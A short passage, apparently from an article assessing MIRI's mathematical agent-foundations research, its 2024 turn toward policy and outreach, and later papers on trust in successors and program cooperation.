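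Tsvi Benson-Tilsen said he would probably do something else if steering other researchers towards safety looked too hard, MIRI's own research was moving too slowly, and powerful AI seemed close. This could happen even if the theorems were correct and useful, because research that is worth doing with 50 years left to develop it may not be worth doing with five.

MIRI turned towards policy and outreach in 2024 because it wanted to buy time. That reflects a change in what it considered most urgent, which is a weak reason to revise a judgement of a proof from 2013. Readers of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* discussed MIRI's new emphasis on cooperation to halt AI progress, and one asked whether it would be better to speed up ways of enhancing human intelligence.

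Researchers have also continued the mathematics, with new papers in 2025 and 2026 on trust in successors, the grain of truth problem and cooperation between programs. By the academic standard, these papers are better evidence for the early results than anything the 2016 reviewers had. They do almost nothing to resolve the advisers' doubts about safety, because they also study idealised agents and simple programs rather than the large learned systems the advisers had in mind.
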